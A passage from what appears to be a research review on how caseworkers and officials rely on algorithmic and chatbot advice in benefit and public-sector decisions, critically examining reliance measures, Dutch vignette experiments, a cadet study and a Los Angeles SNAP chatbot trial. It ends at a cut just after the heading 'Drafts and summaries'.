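Suppose a caseworker expects a job-seeker to be unemployed for 120 days. The software predicts 200 days, and the caseworker changes the estimate to 160. The weight of advice is (160 − 120) / (200 − 120) = 40/80 = 0.5, so the caseworker moved halfway to the software's prediction. A value of 0 means the advice did not change the estimate, and 1 means the caseworker adopted the prediction completely.

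The value can fall outside this range. A caseworker who reacts against the prediction and goes down to 110 days has a weight of −10/80, or −0.125. If the software also predicts 120 days, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. Some researchers therefore divide the absolute distance moved by the sum of that distance and the absolute distance still left to the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. The caseworker who chose 160 scores 0.5. But the one who went down to 110 scores 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1, which looks like slight agreement even though the caseworker moved away from the advice.

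Neither version shows whether the caseworker was right to move toward the software's estimate. If the job-seeker finds work after 120 days, the software made the caseworker's estimate worse, but if it takes 200 days, the caseworker should have moved further. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving about half the weight to well-intentioned advice is generally rational if the advice is independent of one's own estimate. A caseworker's and a model's estimates are not fully independent when they are based on the same file. An average can also mislead, because an office where half the staff ignore the software and half copy it has the same average, 0.5, as one where everyone moves halfway toward the software's estimate.

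The pathologists averaged 0.51 on the absolute-distance measure, rising from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but by the benchmark they cite, 0.5 could equally be sensible use of advice. Their stronger evidence is that the experts moved towards the AI's estimates even when these were inaccurate, although less than when they were accurate.

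### Appropriate reliance as two rates

For decisions that can be judged right or wrong, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of reliance that accounts for whether the AI's advice was correct. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the exact definitions of the measure's two rates.

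Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right. If they switch in 70 of 100 such cases, the rate is 0.7. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. If they keep it in 20 of 50 such cases, the rate is 0.4. A perfect decision-maker would score 1 on both.

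The rate of 0.7 is misleading on its own, because this person switched in 70 percent of cases when the AI was right but also in 60 percent when it was wrong. They could barely tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched at random in 65 percent of cases would score 0.65 and 0.35, nearly as good as this person's 0.7 and 0.4. If the decisions have only two possible answers, such as eligible or not, this person ends up right in 90 of the 150 disagreements. They would have been right in 100 if they had copied the AI every time, and in 50 if they had ignored it.

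The two rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that without an initial disagreement, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI. But when a caseworker and the AI make the same mistake on a claim, it still matters to the claimant, and an agency would have to count these cases separately.

Both rates also require a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's recommendation, which 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis recorded. Benefit offices seldom have one, because the flag is often on the screen when the caseworker opens the file. Asking for a first answer may change behaviour. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people use AI more appropriately when they form a hypothesis before seeing its recommendation, so these experiments could understate overreliance in offices where the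 flag comes first.

Beck and colleagues used two simpler rates that don't require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. An agency could calculate both by re-examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, but it would not learn which mistakes its caseworkers would have made without the software.

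### Why agreement proves little

Agencies can more easily count how often caseworkers follow the system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 150 of them wrong, and staff override 10. Staff have corrected at most 10 of the 150 errors, and none if every override changed a correct recommendation.

We can't tell from a 1 percent override rate whether caseworkers rely on a system too much or too little unless we also know how often the system errs. If it errs in 1 percent of 1,000 cases, 10 overrides could have corrected every error. If it errs in half a percent, at least 5 of the 10 overrides changed a correct output. This limits what anyone can conclude from the very low override rate in Polish job centres.

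Caseworkers may often agree with the software without being influenced by it. Suppose caseworkers and the software would independently reach the same answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and caseworkers switch to the software's answer in half of the other 100. Final agreement is 95 percent, but the software changed only 50 decisions. Researchers who record caseworkers' first answers can report the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which caseworkers switch, alongside the agreement rate. Here it is 50 percent. The switch fraction doesn't show whether the switches improved the decisions.

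### What a test of automation bias needs

If nothing in a file contradicts an AI's wrong flag, accepting the flag may be the best decision the caseworker can make. A test of automation bias therefore has to include contrary evidence, such as an employer's letter that explains a drop in income, and should record whether the caseworker opened it.

The participants must also be able to understand that evidence. In the greenhouse gas experiment, they caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who missed the second kind may not have known the rule. Similarly, a caseworker may accept a chatbot's wrong answer about student eligibility because they do not know the policy rather than because they defer to the machine.

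Finally, a test has to separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general. An agency could give caseworkers the same claim, with a letter that clearly supports the claimant, and randomly assign them to receive no advice, an AI recommendation to cut the benefit, or the same recommendation in the same words from an experienced colleague. Suppose 10 percent wrongly cut the benefit without advice and 30 percent do so with the AI recommendation, an increase of 20 percentage points. If 30 percent also cut it when the colleague recommends it, there is no sign of special deference to automation. If only 20 percent follow the colleague, that would suggest special deference to automation, while 40 percent would suggest algorithm aversion. Survey experiments with Dutch officials have compared algorithmic and human advice in this way.

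Comparisons between separate studies are weak evidence of whether people rely more on advice from algorithms than on advice from people. Rosbach and colleagues infer that people may adopt algorithmic advice more readily, because participants gave it an average weight of about 0.45 in one study, compared with about 0.3 in research on advice from people. The tasks and the quality of the advice differed between those studies, and either difference could explain the gap.

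## Survey experiments with officials and citizens

In a survey experiment, researchers give participants a short description of a case, called a vignette, and randomly vary one detail, such as who gave the advice. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would produce, that detail caused the difference. Researchers can therefore separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general. The main experiments with officials and other professionals concern teachers' contracts, police searches, hiring, lending and military aircraft, not decisions to award or refuse benefits.

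### Algorithms compared with human experts

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

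The three scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation. Anyone who dropped that teacher followed the score rather than the written evaluations. The researchers took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good reputation.

Study 1 tested 605 members of the public in February 2020. They are relevant because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Only 11.5 percent followed the algorithm's lowest score, and 11.9 percent followed the experts'. About four in five people in each group dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The odds ratio for following the algorithm compared with the experts was 0.96 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.58), where 1 means no difference. If 11.9 percent follow the experts, that interval is compatible with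 7 to 18 percent following the algorithm.

Study 1 could therefore have missed a sizeable effect. The researchers chose the sample size assuming that 30 percent would follow the experts. Far fewer did, so the study had less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than planned. Study 2, with 904 other citizens, gave a similar result, 10.8 percent against 9.5 percent. Together, the two studies give an odds ratio of 1.07, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.48. At the top of that interval, about 15 percent would follow the algorithm and 10.5 percent the experts. In 1,000 such cases, about 40 more people would lose their jobs because the score came from a machine. The results make a large extra deference to algorithms unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

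Study 3 included 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. They were less likely to follow the algorithm (4.8 percent) than to follow the experts (8.6 percent), with an odds ratio of 0.54 (interval 0.34 to 0.83). This result fits algorithm aversion and is the opposite of automation bias.

None of the three studies can show whether participants relied on the scores too much or too little, because the teachers are fictitious and there is no correct answer. If a score really is 95 percent accurate, following it against a colleague's brief remarks may be sensible, and the roughly nine in ten participants who didn't follow it may have relied on it too little.

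*What is Human in Judgment?* compared military cadets with the public on a task that had right and wrong answers. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The 236 cadets, from the US Military Academy at West Point, took part in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries. When the AI was wrong, the predicted probability of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets (interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

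The paper calls this automation bias, but the human analyst had almost the same influence as the AI. Across correct and incorrect advice, cadets switched in 6.5 percent of cases with the AI and 6.1 percent with the analyst, while the public switched in 12.1 percent with the AI and 11.1 percent with the analyst. The cadets seem to have been less easily swayed by either source. Like the first two Dutch studies, these results suggest that the source of advice makes little difference.

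The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain the result, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Skill at the task could also explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five trials give only a rough measure of skill. If skill was the main reason, an agency would reduce overreliance more by teaching caseworkers the benefit rules than by warning them about AI.

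The same paper reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These figures are doubtful. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the number of all their easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, 44 percent with AI, or about 519). If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with them, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would be counted as rejecting good advice.

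### A Moroccan-Dutch name

Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for the rest she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent, which left 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

The citizens dropped the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3 percent of cases (47 of 383) when she was called El Amrani and in 8.6 percent (35 of 409) when she had a Dutch name. The odds ratio was 1.50, but its confidence interval, from 0.95 to 2.40, includes 1, which would mean no effect. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count the result as significant because they had predicted its direction, which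 halves that figure to 4 percent. Among participants who had clearly read the task properly, the difference was smaller and no longer significant.

| Share who dropped the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

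Nearly all of the citizens' bias appeared when the score came from human experts; when it came from the algorithm, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce selective adherence. But it offers very little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a summary on the website of Busuioc's university, VU Amsterdam, states that the research found selective adherence to algorithms. It leaves out the civil servants' results, which went the other way.

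The design also cannot distinguish selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so participants who trusted the score more because of her name (selective adherence) look the same as those who would have dropped her whatever her score (ordinary discrimination). Researchers could separate the two by giving El Amrani the 6 or the 8 in some versions, or by showing some participants no scores. In a benefit office, removing the software would stop selective adherence but not ordinary discrimination.

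### The childcare benefits scandal as an explanation

Civil servants were less likely to drop the lowest-scoring teacher when she was called El Amrani: 5.0 percent did so, compared with 8.3 percent when she had a different name (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.35 to 0.91). This interval does not overlap with the one for citizens, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and the survey went out that February. The researchers argue that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

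The results for the algorithm give this explanation some support. Of the civil servants, 63 percent knew that public bodies used algorithms, and 33 percent of the whole sample mentioned the scandal as an example. Among the 498 who had not known, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distrust of the algorithm was therefore concentrated among people who had heard of government algorithms, as the explanation predicts, although the group who had not is too small to rule out some distrust there too.

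The evidence about the name is weaker, because the article does not similarly compare civil servants who knew of the scandal with those who did not. El Amrani's advantage was also about the same whether the score came from experts (3.6 percentage points) or the algorithm (3.2), so if the scandal taught civil servants something, the lesson was about ethnic discrimination in general.

The civil servants were also older (55 on average, against 48), more often men and more often highly educated. In study 2, the effect of the name did not vary significantly with age, gender, education or income. This is weak evidence against these differences being the cause, because only 82 people in study 2's analysis followed the score. The task also changed slightly. In study 3 the lowest score always went to the teacher with the best written evaluation, whereas in study 2 it sometimes went to the one with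 a mixed evaluation. Study 2 found similar results in both cases, so this change probably matters little.

A harder problem is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The civil servants belonged to a survey panel run by a government-owned research programme, and a single Moroccan name among three teachers makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. The researchers promised anonymity and believe the answers were sincere. But people who had simply stopped discriminating would have treated the two names alike. These participants favoured El Amrani, as one would expect from people taking special care not to discriminate, or not to be seen to discriminate.

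The scandal would have strengthened both motives, so we can't tell from study 3 which one drove the results. The difference matters for benefit decisions because a caseworker who was managing appearances in a survey may behave differently with a real claim that nobody else is likely to read. A better test would repeat the study with civil servants in a country without such a scandal and spread several minority names across the scores. Until then, study 3 is weak evidence that officials are free of selective adherence.

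### Advice that confirms a prior judgement

Prior beliefs can also come from professional experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought*, studied this with 124 Dutch police officers, who together completed 294 vignettes about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. The officers chose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place an experienced officer would choose. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by the highway in fast cars, so a position near the highway matched professional judgement.

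Officers rated their trust in advice that matched this judgement at about 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated their trust in advice that went against it at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching advice raised trust by 0.38 points (with an interval from 0.13 to 0.62), but explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it.

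Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already think. Their main analysis supports the claim about trust better than the claim about following, because it does not compare how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because an officer who ignored the AI would still choose the place it recommended whenever the two agreed. The study originally included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown how many officers would have chosen each place unaided, but the researchers left it out of the analysis. The officers rated conflicting advice above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not dismiss it outright.

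If caseworkers respond the same way, they may catch wrong flags that look odd to them but also discount correct ones they didn't expect. Explanations might not help much, though a study of this size could have missed a small benefit.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment in which hiring and banking professionals chose between applicants with the help of a "fair" or a "generic" model. Unlike the Dutch studies, it had measurable outcomes, because the applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Gaudeul and colleagues paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever one they had. But they chose the applicant it graded higher only about 55 percent of the time, even when its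 overall grades differed by two points, and they earned no more than professionals without AI.

The professionals therefore relied on the models too little. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, but underreliance is a safer description because nobody received the same advice from a human expert for comparison. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reports that the professionals "largely ignored" the advice. This is a slight overstatement, because the advice still changed which gender they favoured. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the generic model, which preferred men, favoured men.

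The paper also concludes that professionals followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But those preferences influenced their decisions about as much without a model, which is a reason to doubt that this was selective adherence. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with a model that tends to recommend men, even if the model has no influence on them. To show selective adherence, researchers would have to find that the advice changed more decisions when it matched the person's preference.

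### What vignettes isolate and what they miss

Vignettes can isolate a single cause because, unlike an agency's records, they keep everything else in the file the same. Researchers can also deliberately supply wrong advice without anyone losing a benefit.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI than other people, who overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when they were paid for guessing accurately. The surveys provide evidence about whether claimants would accept such decisions, but not about how caseworkers would make them.

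*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado worked on real past cases in a secure test environment. The researchers randomly assigned whether adjudicators had help from a language model, which suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators rated the tool highly, and questions written with it were substantially better than those in the historical records. But they were no better than the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI in the same test, and the tool saved no time. The unaided adjudicators must therefore also have improved on the historical records, possibly because people work more carefully when they know that somebody will assess the result. If so, vignettes may understate how often a caseworker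 accepts a wrong flag on an ordinary day.

These experiments largely leave out caseload. The Dutch school-board participants made one decision, the police officers at most three and the hiring and banking professionals twelve. The cadets had only seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, but a few minutes of time pressure is different from a backlog of claims that continues from one day to the next. The tasks also limit participants' options. The school-board participants had to drop one teacher, while a caseworker can approve every claim, phone the claimant or ask for another document.

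Officials in a vignette experiment may also be working outside their own field, as were the civil servants who made decisions about teachers. Ziadeh and Knoche found two studies in which people with professional knowledge showed automation bias on tasks that did not match their work. A caseworker's reliance on AI in a task about teachers or aircraft may therefore not reliably predict how they handle a housing claim.

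These experiments also leave out supervisors, who may have more influence than the AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the hiring and banking professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Anonymous surveys don't reproduce the pressure on a caseworker whose manager asks about every override.

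Repeated use could change the results most. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more to algorithms after long experience with ones that work well, and Selten and colleagues call for research on this. Earlier research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has more reason to stop checking than a survey participant who sees a single score.

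Real consequences are the hardest thing for these experiments to imitate. The hiring and banking professionals had only a few euros at stake, and nobody lost a job because of the Dutch experiments. A benefit refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the caseworker may have to answer an appeal. These stakes might make caseworkers check a flag more closely, or follow the system to avoid blame.

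## A randomised test of chatbot answers given to caseworkers

A trial in Los Angeles resembled benefit work much more closely than the experiments on teachers and aircraft. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, asked 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations to answer 45 multiple-choice questions each about SNAP food benefits in California. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. They help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but government agencies decide the claims.

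The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They set the chatbots' accuracy at ten levels, from 24 of the 45 questions right (53 percent) to all 45. More than half of the 94 caseworkers got a chatbot that made at most two mistakes. Because every question had a known answer, the trial could measure overreliance and underreliance, which the Dutch school-board experiments could not.

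### Building the questions

The questions are based on real mistakes by SNAP agencies. Gosciak and colleagues took common errors from federal quality-control records for 2017 to 2022 and kept only those that the agency had caused, for example by ignoring information a household had reported. They had the language model GPT-4 write questions about each kind of error. Experts who had worked as SNAP quality-control auditors in two states revised the questions and identified the right answers, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. This produced 770 questions, of which the trial used 89.

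Each question came with a card describing the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An elderly client on Social Security can deduct it, but a younger client without a disability cannot.

The researchers asked two versions of GPT-4o the questions many times, using the instructions from a chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. With the SNAP experts, they picked the most helpful correct answer to each question and, for 35 of the 89 questions, the most plausible wrong one. Caseworkers therefore saw errors that a language model had actually made, but these were probably harder to spot than its average error.

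### A gap that widens as the chatbot improves

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent they would have got by guessing. Those whose chatbot was 53 to 73 percent accurate scored 57 percent. Scores rose to 73 percent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 percent accurate, and to 76 percent with chatbots that were 96 to 100 percent accurate.

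Every caseworker could have matched their chatbot's accuracy by copying its answers. The chatbots in these three bands were right about 63, 87 and 98 percent of the time, weighted by the number of caseworkers at each level, and caseworkers scored 6, 14 and 22 percentage points lower. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They place its start at about 80 percent chatbot accuracy and find it most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On hard questions, even caseworkers whose chatbot made no mistakes scored only 65 percent.

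The name covers two claims. The gap clearly widens as chatbots improve, but it is less certain that caseworkers' scores level off. A straight line, on which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.57 points to the caseworker's score, explains 45 percent of the variation in scores, while the three bands explain 43 percent. Any line with a slope below 1 produces a widening gap without a plateau. This line predicts that caseworkers in the top band would score about 6 points more than those in the middle band. They scored 3 points more, but the middle band had only 17 people, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

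This matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for a better chatbot. If there is a plateau, improving the chatbot's accuracy from 90 to 98 percent would raise caseworkers' scores very little. If scores rise in a straight line, it would raise them by 4 or 5 points.

### Overreliance and underreliance in the same people

Caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. After the test they estimated, on average, that 76 percent of its suggestions were correct. The correlation between their estimates and the chatbot's real accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right therefore gave about the same estimates as those whose chatbot was wrong on nearly half the questions.

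Caseworkers reported using about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the share they agreed with did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots either. A caseworker's past rate of agreement predicted whether they would agree with the next suggestion much better than quality did.

A caseworker who accepts suggestions at the same rate whether they are right or wrong will rely on the chatbot both too much and too little. Suppose the caseworker accepts 70 percent of suggestions and the chatbot is correct on 36 of 45 questions. The caseworker will reject about 11 correct suggestions and accept about 6 wrong ones.

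Trials in other fields have also found both errors, though in different proportions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI had low confidence and showed them its two leading answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

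*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing default judgments with AI generally did better than either people or the AI alone. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers checked each case against a list of requirements, and they followed some wrong AI recommendations but caught most of them. The Los Angeles caseworkers, by contrast, did worse on average than their chatbots in all three bands. One likely reason is that a court reviewer can compare a recommendation with the case file, while the caseworkers had to know the SNAP rule from memory.

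### The accuracy at which help breaks even

To measure the effect of a single suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. These were harder than average, and caseworkers without help got 38 percent of them right. The researchers classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how well caseworkers without help did on them.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
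|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers knew the most. They lowered accuracy by 45 points on those questions but by only 9 on hard ones, which most caseworkers would have got wrong anyway. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by about 10 points on easy questions and 45 on hard ones.

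The last column is this report's own arithmetic, not a result of the trial. It gives the chatbot accuracy at which caseworkers would do equally well with and without suggestions. If N, C and W are their accuracy with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one, and p is the chatbot's accuracy, the break-even point is where

p × C + (1 − p) × W = N, so p = (N − W) / (C − W)

For easy questions, the chatbot's break-even accuracy is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3 / 55.7, or 81 percent. A chatbot that is right less often than that would make caseworkers less accurate on questions they can mostly answer themselves.

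The calculation assumes that people respond to a given suggestion the same way however accurate the chatbot is overall, and the trial supports this. With the type of suggestion and the difficulty held constant, raising a chatbot's overall accuracy by 10 points changed caseworkers' accuracy on a question by about a tenth of a point, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way. This might not hold in an office where staff use the same chatbot for a year and learn about its mistakes.

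The break-even point for easy questions is the least reliable, because it is based on only four questions. If unaided accuracy on them were 70 percent instead of 75, the break-even point would fall to 72 percent, and at 80 percent accuracy it would rise to 90. Some questions also probably count as easy only because the small unaided group happened to do well on them, and some as hard because it happened to do badly. This would make the 81 percent figure for easy questions somewhat too high and the 17 percent figure for hard ones too low.

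A more serious problem is that the unaided caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up. At work, nearly half of the participants use Google more than once a day, and many also ask colleagues or consult policy manuals. If this raised their accuracy on medium questions from 53.9 to 70 percent, and they responded to suggestions as they did in the test, the chatbot would have to be 84 percent accurate to break even, not 56. The 17 percent figure for hard questions is even less useful as a standard for buying a chatbot, because it mainly reflects that caseworkers without help did no better than guessing.

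Nava's real chatbot got 85 percent of the trial's multiple-choice questions right. On open-ended versions of the same questions, which are more like what caseworkers type, it got 76 percent. Given the break-even points, these scores suggest that the chatbot would clearly help caseworkers on hard questions and might hurt them on easy ones. However, chatbots are probably more accurate on easy questions than they are overall, since the researchers found usable wrong answers to few of the easy ones. An agency would therefore have to measure accuracy separately for routine and unusual questions.

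Gosciak and colleagues conclude that unused correct suggestions are a much larger problem than wrong suggestions that caseworkers follow. Their figures support this for overall accuracy. If caseworkers answered 100 questions like these 35 with a chatbot that was right on 85 of them, they would still get about 23 of those 85 wrong. The 15 wrong suggestions would lead them to get only about 3 questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. But a client who receives one of those 3 wrong answers is worse off because of the chatbot, while clients who receive the other 23 are no worse off than they would have been without it.

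### Does a lack of trust explain the gap?

Gosciak and colleagues believe the gap comes from a lack of trust, and there is some evidence for this. Caseworkers with near-perfect chatbots underestimated them, and those who believed their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, even after adjusting for its real accuracy.

But most caseworkers did not distrust the chatbot in general. Of those who saw suggestions, 76 percent rated them very or extremely helpful, and nobody chose "not at all helpful". Distrust also fits poorly with the results on easy questions, where wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 75 to 29.7 percent. Caseworkers who distrusted the chatbot would probably have kept answers they knew to be right.

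Mistakes during the test did not make people lose trust in the chatbots either. Of the 51 caseworkers with the best chatbots, 19 saw no wrong suggestions and 15 saw one, which the researchers had placed at question 43 or 44. These 34 people saw only correct suggestions for the first 42 questions. If they became suspicious, it was because they had doubts from the start or mistook correct suggestions for wrong ones.

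Carelessness is another possible explanation, since 37 percent of all participants failed an attention check halfway through the test. But those who passed scored 76.6 percent with the best chatbots, almost the same as the whole group. Some caseworkers who seemed to reject the chatbot's answer may have picked the wrong option by mistake, because they had to match a paragraph from the chatbot to one of four or five answers.

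The main cause is more likely that caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. A caseworker who misremembers a SNAP rule will reject a correct suggestion that contradicts their memory, however much they like the chatbot. Researchers could test this by asking caseworkers how sure they are of their own answer before showing them the suggestion. If caseworkers reject correct suggestions mainly when they are sure of a wrong answer, reassuring them about the chatbot's quality will help less than giving them a way to check the rule.

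### How far the trial is from a benefit decision

Agency staff who decide SNAP claims have more training on the programme than these advisers and usually deal with fewer programmes. They would therefore find more of the questions easy, so correct suggestions would probably help them less and wrong ones could do more harm. They also have the file in front of them and may have to defend a refusal on appeal. But an adviser's mistake can be harder to discover. If an adviser wrongly tells a mother she does not qualify, she may never apply, and no agency will record a refusal.

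The trial also made the chatbot easier to use than it would be at work. The caseworkers did not have to notice that they needed help, write a question or decide which facts to include. The right answer was always among the options. The caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they regularly met, so the results apply more to unusual cases than to everyday work.

Caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they were not simply clicking through to finish sooner. The caseworkers who failed the attention check do not explain the harm from wrong suggestions either. Among those who passed, a wrong suggestion on an easy question reduced accuracy from 78.7 to 23.9 percent, a larger drop than in the whole group.

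In the trial, changing the client's gender or age on the card, where this did not affect the right answer, made no significant difference to caseworkers' accuracy, with or without chatbot suggestions. This is only weak evidence against selective adherence, because the cards did not vary ethnicity and a question about a rule leaves less room for stereotypes than a judgement about whether someone is telling the truth.

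Caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the medical travel costs. On the four questions of this kind, they were right 33.1 percent of the time without help and 6.9 percent with a wrong suggestion. Four questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but real claims often depend on such details.

### The chatbot in daily use

Nava also tried out its chatbot in real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Unlike the suggestions in the trial, this chatbot's answers cited their sources, which Nava had vetted.

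About 65 percent of the caseworkers used the chatbot. They entered 14 questions or requests each on average, or one a week, and use declined over time. Staff who worked with the same clients for a long time used it less than staff at organisations that handled clients quickly. When asked whether they would recommend it to a colleague, 40 percent were enthusiastic. The overall score of 11, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors, implies that about 29 percent were detractors.

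The pilot did not establish that the chatbot made the work easier. Chen and colleagues call the evidence of lower learning and psychological costs promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry on the same evaluation, states that the tool reduced learning costs, a stronger claim than the evaluators make.

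Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot, which Nava developed, improves accuracy by an estimated 40 percent. This estimate comes from the randomised trial, not from advice that caseworkers gave clients during the pilot. It is a relative figure, as accuracy in the trial rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49 percent. More than half of the caseworkers in that average had chatbots far more accurate than Nava's. Nava's staff helped to write both evaluations.

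In the pilot, some caseworkers never asked the chatbot at all, a kind of underreliance that the trial could not show. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some forgot about it because they rarely needed it, and others preferred official websites. Some found that it lacked information about local services or worried that its rules were out of date. Others felt they already knew the answer. This last group avoids wrong suggestions on questions they can answer themselves, where the trial found the most harm. But people who are confident and mistaken also see no reason to ask, so a chatbot that only responds to questions cannot correct them.

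Similar tools are now reaching people closer to the decision. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes a pilot of a SNAP policy assistant for caseworkers who administer benefits. The assistant is based on Anthropic's Claude models.

The British Home Office has tested a policy search tool with officials who decide asylum claims. According to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case finding policy information than a comparison group. The officials logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the two groups' units for their availability. Quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups. Asylum is a different field from benefits, but the result suggests that a chatbot can save time when it replaces a long search, even though the chatbot in the randomised trial saved none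 on short questions.

### Drafts and summaries

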